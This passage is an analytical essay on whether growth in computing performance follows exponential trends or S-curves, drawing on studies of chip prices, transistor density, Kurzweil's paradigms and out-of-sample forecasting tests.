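Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current still leaks through below it. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to fall by at least 60 millivolts to cut the leakage to a tenth, however small the transistor is. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt therefore increases leakage about tenfold or more. While thresholds were high, leakage was so small that designers could accept several such increases.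 By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a substantial part of a processor's power use, and supply voltages settled near one volt.

The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the stall in clock speeds mainly to power. Hotter chips could still be cooled, but processors already used so much power that further increases no longer made clear economic sense.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only with work that can be divided. If a share p of a program can run on N cores at once, Amdahl's law says that it runs faster by a factor of

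1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, eight cores give a speedup of 4.7 and 64 cores a speedup of 8.8. The speedup stays below 10 even if the number of cores grows exponentially.

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found a milder slowdown using SPEC scores for Intel's desktop chips. Performance rose by 60% a year in 1990–2000 and 41% in 2000–2004. It still rose by 29% a year in 2004–2013 on a score that gives more credit for multiple cores.

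Estimates of single-core performance growth differ even for the same years. Jeff Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) quotes Nvidia's Bill Dally, who had predicted growth of 19% a year after 2004 but thought it had turned out closer to 5%. It also mentions a graph from the chip maker AMD that shows a recent decline in single-core performance. Over eight years, growth of 5% a year multiplies performance by 1.5, while the textbook's 23% multiplies it by 5.2. All these estimates show a slowdown after 2004, but they differ too much to establish the shape of the curve.

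Growth in energy efficiency slowed too. Jonathan Koomey and co-authors reported in 2011 that computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. Koomey later found that the doubling time for computers running at full load lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. The original fit covered 63 years of data, so nine slower years at the end barely affected it.

The power formula explains why efficiency gains slowed. The energy for one switch is proportional to C × V², so under Dennard scaling each 30% shrink cut that energy by about two-thirds. With a fixed voltage, the same shrink saves only 30%. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years, a 30% saving per generation doubles efficiency about every four years. Engineers have done better by other means, such as specialised processors. The most efficient supercomputer performed 4.5 billion operations per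 joule in late 2013 and about 73 billion in mid-2025, a doubling every 2.9 years.

### Did chips stop getting cheaper?

Prices are harder to interpret than speeds because they also depend on competition and demand, as memory shows most clearly. Tuomi cites a price index for memory chips that fell by 41% a year in 1974–1979, 37% in 1980–1985 and only 19% in 1986–1996. In another series, memory prices fell by about 54% a year in 1995–2001, as transistors quickly became cheaper to make and a glut squeezed manufacturers' margins. AI Impacts found that memory became ten times cheaper every five years from 1957, but that after 2010 the pace slowed to tenfold in about 14 years. In late 2025, prices rose steeply as AI data centres competed for supply.

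Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 30% a year in 1988–1994, 63% in 1994–2001 and 40% in 2001–2004. Technology explains part of the acceleration. Byrne and colleagues found that the time Intel took to shrink the smallest feature on its chips by 30% dropped from 2.9 years to 1.9 years in the mid-1990s. It stayed at 1.9 years until 2014, so the pace of shrinking can't explain why prices fell more slowly after 2001. Profit margins may explain some of the difference. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast* raises the possibility that changes in Intel's margins contributed to the steep declines, and those margins recovered from a low point after 2001.

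The following decade is the most disputed. The official US producer price index for microprocessors fell by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 26% in 2004–2009 and only 6% in 2009–2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that most of this slowdown is an artefact of list prices.

The official index compares each chip's price with the same chip's price a period later. Suppose a chip costs $300, and a year later Intel sells one twice as fast for $300. If Intel also cuts the old chip's price to $150, the index halves. If the old chip stays on the price list at $300, the index doesn't move, although a dollar now buys twice the speed. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel charged these list prices or gave unlisted discounts.

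They therefore built a hedonic index, which estimates the price of a given quality rather than a given chip. For each pair of neighbouring years, they regressed the logarithm of a chip's price on the logarithm of its SPEC score and the year. The effect of the year is the price change at constant performance. Using only prices from early in a chip's life, they found that prices at constant performance fell 42%, 46% and 42% a year in the three periods, with no slowdown.

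If price-performance followed a logistic curve, the two indexes would lead to opposite forecasts. The official index implies that quality per dollar grew less than a tenth as fast in 2009–2013 as in 2000–2004, which would have put price-performance at more than 90% of its ceiling by then. The hedonic index shows no sign of a ceiling.

But the hedonic result depends heavily on method. When Byrne and colleagues included prices from a chip's whole life, the estimated price decline for 2009–2013 shrank from 42% to 27% a year. When they measured quality by technical characteristics such as clock speed and memory instead of SPEC scores, it shrank to 14%, close to earlier results by the economist Kenneth Flamm.

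In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm defends the use of technical characteristics. In his model, a small set of them explains 99% of the variation in benchmark performance between processors. Many also affect production costs, which is another reason to include them. Byrne and colleagues object that their own quality index, based on technical characteristics, stayed flat in 2010–2013 while benchmark scores continued to rise. They suspect that clock speed, which had stalled, had too much influence on the index. Benchmarks are the better measure of what users gained.

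Even so, a decline of 42% a year overstates the improvement in price-performance. Around 2010, a chip with a 10% higher score cost almost 30% more, so the hedonic index counts a 10% gain in speed as a much larger gain in quality. In the same study, list prices of new chips fell by 11% a year in 2000–2013, with no slowdown near the end, while performance rose by 41% a year before 2004 and 29% afterwards. Together, these figures imply that performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years before 2004 and every 1.9 years afterwards. By this simpler measure, progress slowed much less than the official index suggests.

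Byrne and colleagues, quoted in Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, acknowledge that if microprocessors kept getting cheaper so quickly, computers should have too, but the official price index for computers fell slowly. They suspect that this index may also be wrong. Better data may not settle the question soon, since Flamm noted in 2017 that private data on chip prices were getting worse and that public US data did not exist.

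Other series have similar problems. For personal computers in the late 1990s, one study that Tuomi cites found a price decline of 41% a year and another found 17%. The date assigned to a chip is also partly a matter of choice, and that choice can make an uneven trend look straight. A 16-kilobit memory chip became available in 1976, but Tuomi thinks it could equally be dated to 1983, based on when it shipped in volume.

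### Different measures slowed at different times

Supercomputers kept improving at the same pace for years after clock speeds stalled. The TOP500 list has ranked the fastest machines since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The leader performed about 60 billion operations per second in June 1993, 34 quadrillion in June 2013 and 1.74 quintillion in June 2025. The top speed doubled every 1.05 years in the first two decades and every 2.1 years after that. Supercomputers can be made faster by adding processors, so these rates depend partly on budgets and electricity supplies.

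Growth in the number of transistors on the largest chips has slowed least. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip from 2024, has 104 billion transistors. That is a doubling about every 25 months since the Pentium 4, close to Moore's revised rate. The comparison is generous, because Blackwell is a different type of processor and each piece of silicon is several times larger than a Pentium 4.

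| Measure | Period | Change per year | Doubling time (halving time for prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors (Tuomi) | first decade from 1971 | +46% | 1.8 years |
| | after the 80386 | +29% | 2.8 years |
| | Pentium to Pentium II | +17% | 4.5 years |
| Transistors, Pentium 4 to Blackwell | 2000–2024 | +40% | 2.1 years |
| Speed of a single processor (Hennessy and Patterson) | before the mid-1980s | +25% | 3.1 years |
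| | 1986–2003 | +52% | 1.7 years |
| | 2003–2011 | +23% | 3.3 years |
| | 2011–2015 | +12% | 6.1 years |
| | 2015–2018 | +3.5% | 20 years |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest processor | 1971–2004 | +30% | 2.7 years |
| | 2004–2024 | +2.5% | 27 years |
| Computations per joule (Koomey) | 1946–2009 | +55% | 1.6 years |
| | after 2000 | +31% | 2.6 years |
| Computations per joule, most efficient supercomputer | 2013–2025 | +27% | 2.9 years |
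| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 1993–2013 | +94% | 1.05 years |
| | 2013–2025 | +39% | 2.1 years |
| Memory prices (several series) | 1974–1979 | −41% | 1.3 years |
| | 1986–1996 | −19% | 3.3 years |
| | 1995–2001 | −54% | 0.9 years |
| | 2010–2020 | −15% | 4.2 years |
| Microprocessor prices, official index | 2000–2004 | −48% | 1.1 years |
| | 2009–2013 | −6% | 11 years |
| Microprocessor prices, hedonic index (Byrne and colleagues) | 2000–2004 | −42% | 1.3 years |
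| | 2009–2013 | −42% | 1.3 years |

Progress on most of these measures eventually slowed, but at different times. The slowdown came around 2000 for energy efficiency, in 2003–2004 for single processors and clock speed, around 2010 for memory prices, and around 2013 for the fastest supercomputers. An index that combines them can show a slowdown at almost any date in between, depending on how it weights each one.

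Progress in supercomputers did not slow until a decade after clock speeds stalled. Designers could no longer make each processor much faster, so they used the extra transistors to add more processors. This did little for programs that have to run step by step, but it greatly sped up simulations and other work that can be split among many processors. AI training can be split this way too, so an S-curve fitted to the speed of a single processor would be a poor guide to the computing power available for AI.

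## Can sustained growth be a chain of S-curves?

Some forecasters argue that technology normally advances through handovers like the switch from faster processors to more processors. In their view, each technology follows an S-curve, but a successor takes over as the old one levels off, so overall growth stays exponential.

### Kurzweil's five paradigms

The best-known argument that sustained growth is a chain of S-curves is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He defines a paradigm as a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking transistors to build better computers. In his account, each paradigm gives exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then another replaces it. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors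 and integrated circuits. He calls Moore's law, which covers only the fifth, an S-curve. Across all five, he found that speed per dollar doubled every three years in 1910–1950, every two years in 1950–1966 and every year by 2001.

He explains the acceleration by feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computers become more useful, companies spend more on them. In his equations, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use. With N for spending, this gives

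dW/dt = c·N·W

If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of knowledge, which makes the curve a double exponential. (Kurzweil's written solution has the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do imply a double exponential.)

These equations don't include paradigms or S-curves. They assume that a computation adds as much knowledge late in the process as at the start, which is the point in dispute. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows as the square root of W, then W grows only as the square of time under constant spending.

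Kurzweil also predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and that three-dimensional circuits would become the sixth paradigm. But transistor counts kept growing after 2019, and processors still have most of their transistors in a single layer. He also expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost $1,599 in late 2022, does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 410 trillion per $1,000, or about a fiftieth of the forecast, even without counting the price of the rest of the computer. At standard precision, the card falls short of the forecast by a factor of almost 400.

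If we start from the value Kurzweil's curve gives for 2000, the card implies a doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, depending on the precision. Growth stayed fast, but it did not accelerate as he predicted, and it did not depend on the handover he expected. His claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade is less accurate still. Computing went through its first four paradigms in about 70 years, while the integrated circuit has lasted more than 65.

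### Why companies would switch in time

In 2017 the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis made a more concrete case, arguing that computing keeps growing exponentially only if chips, complete systems and the number of users all do. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, for example, so chip makers need a growing market to pay for the next factory. Chips have an advantage over most products because they consist of huge numbers of identical parts. Engineers can double the number of parts on a chip by shrinking them, but they have no comparable way to double a car's fuel economy six times.

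Denning and Lewis derive the S-curve from adoption. Each user of a technology persuades others to try it, so the number of users grows exponentially at first, then slows as fewer people remain to persuade. Companies therefore try to switch to a new technology when the old one nears its inflection point. But the ceiling in this model is the number of customers. The technology may still have plenty of room to improve when its market is saturated, or it may stop improving while the market is still growing.

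Denning and Lewis's main example of a successful jump is the switch to many processors. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from 64 processors to 8.8 if a tenth of the work is sequential, but they cite a different calculation by John Gustafson. If the data grow with the number of processors while the sequential part stays the same size, 64 processors do 0.1 + 0.9 × 64 ≈ 58 times as much work in the same time. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, doubt that adding processors can keep doubling performance, since only some tasks divide efficiently and no single instruction runs faster. Both sides are right, because Gustafson measures how much work gets done in a given time, while Burg and Ausubel are concerned with how fast a given task runs.

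### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each generation of a technology has a ceiling k times as high as the last, and a new generation arrives every τ years. After n generations, the ceiling has risen by a factor of kⁿ in nτ years. The long-run doubling time is therefore

T = τ·ln 2/ln k

| Each ceiling is higher by a factor of | Years between generations | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 2.1 years |
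| 10 | 9 | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 9 | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 9 | 9.0 years |
| 10 | 6 | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 18 | 5.4 years |

A longer wait between generations slows growth more than a proportionate cut in the gain from each generation. Doubling the wait doubles the doubling time, but halving the gain from tenfold to fivefold lengthens it by only 43%.

Total growth looks smoother when users switch to each new technology earlier. Suppose each technology follows a logistic curve with the same starting growth rate and a ceiling ten times higher than the last. If users switch at half the old ceiling, the new technology is at 5% of its own ceiling and growing at 95% of its starting rate, and the chain averages 78% of the starting rate. If they wait until the old technology reaches 90% of its ceiling, the chain averages only 51%, with long stretches that look like a plateau.

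None of this guarantees sustained growth, because k and τ can change. With a tenfold gain every nine years, performance rises by a factor of ten billion in 90 years. If each generation's gain, measured in logarithms, is instead 20% smaller than the last, the factors are 10, 6.3, 4.4, 3.3 and so on. Performance then rises about 29,000-fold in 90 years, and it can never rise more than 100,000-fold, even if a successor arrives every nine years forever.

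If instead every generation brings a tenfold gain but takes 25% longer to arrive than the one before, performance has no ceiling. It still falls far behind an exponential, growing about 400,000-fold in 90 years. Anyone who uses the chain argument to predict exponential growth therefore has to defend claims about the size and timing of future gains, as well as the existence of successors.

### Six waves in Intel's chips

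Burg and Ausubel looked for a chain of S-curves in data on integrated circuits from Fairchild and processors from Intel, covering 1959 to 2013. They measured transistors per square millimetre, because the usual count of transistors per chip also rises when chips get bigger, and chip area had doubled every 8.3 years. For each year, they kept only the densest product.

They first fitted two exponentials with a break in the early 1970s. Density doubled every 17 months before the break and every 33 months after it, but all the data since 1999 lay above the fitted line. They then fitted the sum of two logistic curves, with inflection points around 1979 and 2008. Each curve took 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Ge and colleagues instead multiply S-curves in their analysis of AI.

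Finally, they divided the record into six logistic waves. They described density as rising at least tenfold within about six years in each wave, then barely changing for at least three. If each cycle lasts nine years, a tenfold gain means density doubles every 2.7 years, and a twentyfold gain means it doubles every 2.1 years. The table gives the size and spacing of the waves, calculated from their fitted values. The published ceiling for wave F lies far outside its confidence interval, probably because of a misprint, so the table uses the interval's midpoint.

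| Wave | Inflection point | Ceiling, transistors per mm² | Ceiling compared with previous wave | Years since previous wave | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 18 | | | |
| B | 1972 | 350 | 19 times | 6 | 1.4 years |
| C | 1980 | 2,800 | 8 times | 8 | 2.6 years |
| D | 1991 | 31,000 | 11 times | 11 | 3.2 years |
| E | 1999 | 680,000 | 22 times | 8 | 1.8 years |
| F | 2008 | about 9 million | 13 times | 9 | 2.4 years |

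On average, the ceiling rose 14-fold every 8.4 years, a doubling time of 2.2 years. The gains did not clearly shrink over time. The waits after the first two waves were longer than the one before them, but they did not keep getting longer.

To compare the fits, Burg and Ausubel used a version of Akaike's criterion with a heavier penalty for extra parameters in small samples. The two exponentials scored −26, the two logistic curves −40 and the six waves −46, where lower is better. The improvement from two exponentials to two logistic curves is substantial, but the case for six waves is much weaker, even though they scored best.

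Six logistic curves have 18 parameters, and the data contain at most 55 annual records. Burg and Ausubel argue that they reduced the risk of overfitting by estimating the timing of the waves directly from the data, but they then fitted the curves to the same data. Their search also looked for steep rises followed by several flat years, so it was likely to find some. The penalty accounts for the parameters of the six waves but not for the search that produced the waves.

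The fit is also suspiciously close. Its typical error is 0.008, which is about 2% if the error is in base-10 logarithms, the scale Burg and Ausubel used for fitting. At the average growth rate, a six-month delay in a chip's release would shift its position relative to the trend by about 17%. A curve that fits such data to within 2% is probably fitting accidents of Intel's product schedule.

Burg and Ausubel link the waves to inventions, including the planar transistor, silicon gates and lithography with deep ultraviolet light. Some of these links are loose. For example, the 80486 processor of 1989, which they link to wave E, was a product that benefited from denser transistors, and the wave's inflection point came ten years later. The industry has produced so many inventions that almost any wave would have a plausible one shortly before it.

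The second of the two logistic curves has a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre and had reached 91% of it by 2013. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. As a forecast of a final ceiling, the curve was therefore too low by a factor of ten within a decade. But Burg and Ausubel had expected another wave, which would bring a tenfold rise.

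Density seems to have grown more slowly since 2008 than a steady chain of S-curves would imply. At the average pace of the six waves, it would have risen about 80-fold between 2008 and 2022. The H100 is only about 20 times as dense as wave F at its inflection point, which means a doubling time of a little over three years. The exact figure is uncertain because the H100 comes from a different manufacturer and is a different type of chip, and some phone processors are denser. Still, the chain seems to have continued, with smaller gains or longer waits.

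Burg and Ausubel also fitted a larger S-curve through the inflection points of the six waves. It levels off after one or two more waves, a result they call speculative. They estimated its ceiling from six points, each itself an estimate, and ceilings estimated this early tend to be too low.

### Steps instead of S-curves

If individual technologies don't follow S-curves, a plateau says little about whether one is finished. In 2005, the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published a test on 14 technologies from four markets. They found long periods without improvement, followed by sudden jumps, and the paths of rival technologies could cross several times or never. Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated for years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put it ahead again. (They later helped turn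 this pattern into a forecasting model, described by Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*.)

The arithmetic of the chain still holds despite this finding, because it depends only on the size of the gains and the time between them. But the finding weakens the advice to switch when the old technology nears its ceiling. An engineer who followed that advice after fitting an S-curve to gas-discharge lamps during the stagnation would have abandoned a technology that later regained the lead.

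Companies' own decisions can even cause the flattening. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, Christensen (1992) considers S-curves useful for describing how an industry replaces one technology with another, but uses the disk drive industry to examine whether they help a single company plan. Some manufacturers gave up ferrite read-write heads because they thought the material was near its limit, while others kept improving the heads for years. When a company moves its engineers to a successor, it stops improving the old technology, whether or not that technology has reached a physical limit.

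In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that new entrants usually won through new architectures, meaning new ways of putting components together, rather than through better components. In one important case, smaller disk drives stored less than the large drives that established customers wanted, but they suited new machines in which size mattered more. A chart of capacity alone would have shown the smaller drives as inferior without showing why they succeeded. Drawing a chain of S-curves on one axis means assuming that old and new technologies compete on the same measure from the start.

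### Is the whole chain an S-curve?

Even if successors keep arriving, the total may level off. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) argued that this was already beginning. He collected 13 lists of milestones between the big bang and the present and treated the milestones as equally important. He then estimated how much complexity each one added from the time until the next, so that half the wait meant twice the gain. Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, partly because it fitted well and partly on grounds of common sense. The logistic implied that complexity had already reached its fastest growth.

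The exponential curve implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve implied none until about 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis had twenty more years of data and found none of the three milestones implied by the exponential. He took this as support for the logistic, and suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

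*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already treats AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet. By Modis's own count, then, a milestone arrived about eight years earlier than the logistic curve predicted. The exponential curve did worse, since it predicted three milestones by 2018 and more soon afterwards. Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050–2052.

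We can infer little about ordinary exponential growth from the failure of that exponential, because steady growth in computing doesn't require the gaps between milestones to keep shrinking. There, the gaps shrink from seven years to three, and if they kept shrinking in proportion, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by the early 2020s.

Modis's choice of milestones is another weakness, because there is no agreed way to decide which events are equally important. The size of the latest gain is also unknown until the next milestone. And a single curve from the big bang onwards may combine different processes. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, analyses the slowing development of the early universe separately from a second pattern of growth in complexity.

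The timing of the predicted peak is suspicious as well. In 2002 Modis thought growth had reached its maximum. In 2025 he placed the peak of complexity itself around the present, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he expects the rise in novelty to begin slowing soon. These forecasts use somewhat different models, but all put the turning point close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues showed that logistic fits tend to do this when the data stop before the inflection point.

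Even if Modis's curve for complexity were correct, it wouldn't show when computing will level off, because he doesn't translate his milestones into computations per dollar or transistors per chip. His general point still stands. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explores a similar combination of the two models, in which smaller S-curves make up a larger one. Modis and Kurzweil agree that computing has a ceiling but disagree about when it will be reached. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit, but expects it to become relevant only in a couple of centuries.

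### How the chain argument could fail

The chain argument can easily become true by definition. If growth continues, whatever sustained it counts as the new paradigm, and if growth stops, proponents can say the next paradigm is late. The Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised a talk by Kurzweil with the claim that "new paradigms always arise to keep up the pace". No slowdown could refute this claim unless Kurzweil also said how long a new paradigm may take to arrive.

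Someone defending sustained growth can also choose a measure that kept growing. MIRI points out that clock speeds fell well short of an industry projection that Kurzweil had used, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Kurzweil usually emphasises price-performance, which is reasonable because most users care about what a computer can do for the money. But a forecaster has to choose the measure before knowing which one will keep growing.

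A testable version would also identify each technology by how it works before anyone looks for waves in its performance, and would set a range for k and τ in advance. That range might have to be wide. In Burg and Ausubel's waves, ceilings rose between 8-fold and 22-fold, at intervals of 6 to 11 years. Over 20 years, the slowest combination would raise density about 40-fold and the fastest about 30,000-fold. A stall of several years would fit within that range, so only a long record could refute the forecast.

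Testing the idea only on computing also biases the result, since people study computing's chain of S-curves because it has lasted so long. In Alexander's example of aircraft speed records, the chain ended because no country had enough reason to pay for the next step. A forecaster who expects another technology to take over in computing should therefore be able to name one that already works on a small scale and say who will pay to develop it.

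## Which kind of curve has forecast technology better?

Anyone can draw a chain of S-curves through a past trend, so out-of-sample tests are a better way to compare the models. Researchers have run them on technologies ranging from beer to transistors. In the largest tests, exponential extrapolation held up well for about ten years, but those tests didn't include any curve with a ceiling. Smaller tests that included S-curves gave mixed results.

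### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly production figures and inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, of which two matter most:

Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−at)

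Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units produced so far, and B, a and w are constants. In this general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time total production doubles. A third formula, Goddard's law, uses annual production instead of total production, on the theory that economies of scale drive progress. The other three formulas were Wright's law with a one-year delay, Wright's law combined with Goddard's, and Wright's law combined with Moore's.

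Nagy and colleagues compared the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to then, and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. Repeating this for all possible starting years gave them about 37,700 forecast errors to analyse.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew at a similar pace for all the formulas in the final comparison. A typical forecast was off by about 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty. Wright's law had some advantage because it forecasts the cost at a given level of production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

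The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws did worse at long horizons, and they attribute this to its extra parameter. An S-curve also has an extra parameter, so its forecasts could suffer in the same way.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. If total production grows at a constant rate g, both formulas describe the same curve, with w = a/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from the two laws miss in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases.

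The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, so w is 0.5. If annual production then stays constant, total production rises 4.5-fold over the next ten years. Cost falls by a factor of 2.1 under Wright's law, compared with 5.7 under Moore's law. Progress can therefore slow because demand stops growing, even if the technology is far from a physical limit. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this, but they suspect that Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's over longer horizons.

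### How fast forecast errors grow

A forecast of future costs is much more useful with an error range, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide that range should be. Earlier studies had usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which treats an unusually bad year as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that a bad year raises all later costs too. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

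y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, τ new shocks will accumulate, which adds K²τ to the variance of the error. Second, the forecaster has estimated μ from only m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimate by τ and therefore its variance by τ². In total,

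variance of the forecast error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

With yearly noise of 0.2, ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance of the forecast error in log cost is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.89, or a factor of e^0.89 ≈ 2.4 in cost. About a third of the time, the forecast will be too high or too low by more than that factor.

The formula assumes that shocks in different years are independent. In real data, one year's shock often also affects the next year's change, so Farmer and Lafond added 63% of the previous year's shock to each year's change. The table shows how this widens the error when K is 0.2 and m is 10.

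| Years ahead | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

A noise level of 0.2 is realistic for computing. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by 39% a year with yearly noise of 0.24. Technologies that improved faster generally had noisier trends, but the transistor's trend was unusually steady for how fast its cost fell. Even so, the one-standard-deviation range for a ten-year forecast from ten years of such data would run from a 36-fold to a 620-fold fall in cost.

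To test the method, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the formula with carry-over predicts. Farmer and Lafond had chosen the 63% to match the size of these errors, but a single number could easily have failed to match all 20 horizons. Forecasts also improved with longer cost histories, up to 17 years. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have been misleading, so this is good evidence that exponential trends tend to persist.

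Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few data series were long enough to test this. This pattern would appear if costs were approaching a floor, which is equivalent to a ceiling on price-performance.

It is hard to detect a ceiling from the error in a single forecast. Suppose a technology's price-performance has been doubling every two years and has reached 10% of the ceiling of a logistic curve. Over the next decade, an exponential forecast gives a 32-fold improvement, but the logistic curve gives only a 7.8-fold one. The forecast is too high by a factor of 4.1, only slightly more than the ordinary ten-year error with carry-over in the table. With dozens of technologies in that position, however, the forecasts would clearly be too high on average. The lack of bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead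 therefore suggests that few of the 53 technologies were that close to a ceiling.

The choice of technologies makes this result look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each full series, including the years they were forecasting, to decide which technologies were improving. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was more likely to be among the 13 they dropped. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so any later levelling-off is missing. Only four series are for hardware such as transistors, memory chips and hard disks.

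### Tests that included S-curves

S-curves have forecast well where growth has an obvious ceiling. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam fitted 17 growth curves to 20 years of data on telephone penetration in 15 countries and tested them on the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, local logistic and Gompertz curves significantly outperformed more complicated curves such as the extended logistic. But demand for computation has no limit comparable to the obvious one on how many telephones a population needs.

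Meade and Islam later sorted 29 forecasting models into three classes by when the inflection point comes. Using simulated data, they found in *Technological Forecasting* that a class of plausible models was easier to identify than the best model, so they combined forecasts. Combining reduces the error from choosing the wrong curve, but it works less well when the question is whether growth will stop. For the invented series in the first section, the exponential fitted in logarithms gives 588 for period 6 and the S-curve gives 154. Their average on a logarithmic scale is about 300, which would be far off whichever curve was right.

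Sood and colleagues directly compared forecasts from exponential and S-shaped curves. They used 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries, and measured performance rather than cost. For each technology, they held back the last five years of data and forecast them from the earlier years.

The researchers' own step-and-wait model has one part that predicts the size of the next jump in performance and another that predicts how long performance will stay flat before it. Both parts use the technology's own history and what is typical of the other technologies. Magnetic storage, for example, improved by about 42% per jump, with an average wait of 1.25 years, so its performance doubled about every two and a half years.

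The next table shows each method's median error, measured in logarithms. The last column covers versions that also used explanatory variables, such as the year a technology was introduced and how many rivals it had.

| Method | Error without explanatory variables | Error with explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Bass (an S-curve from research on how products spread) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
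| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change from the last known value | 0.24 | |

If these are natural logarithms, an error of 0.45 is a factor of about 1.6 and an error of 0.20 is a factor of about 1.2. Without explanatory variables, all three S-curves clearly beat the exponential, but assuming no progress for five years beat all three. Many of these technologies hardly improved in the test period, so the S-curves probably did well because they predicted less growth than the exponential, not because their ceilings were accurate.

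The S-curves lost their advantage once Sood and colleagues added explanatory variables. The exponential was then closer than the logistic for 12 technologies, the logistic was closer for 10, and the two tied for three.

The step-and-wait model performed best on this measure, but that doesn't settle the argument in favour of S-curves, because the model has no ceiling. It predicts further jumps indefinitely, so it is a model of sustained growth with pauses. It also suits the way Sood and colleagues built their data. They recorded the best product on the market each year, which produces a flat line until someone sells a better one. When they measured errors relative to the level of performance, the model with explanatory variables only tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves, at 7%. Five years is also too short to show which technologies were approaching a lasting ceiling.

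### Ceilings that came later than expected, and one that came early

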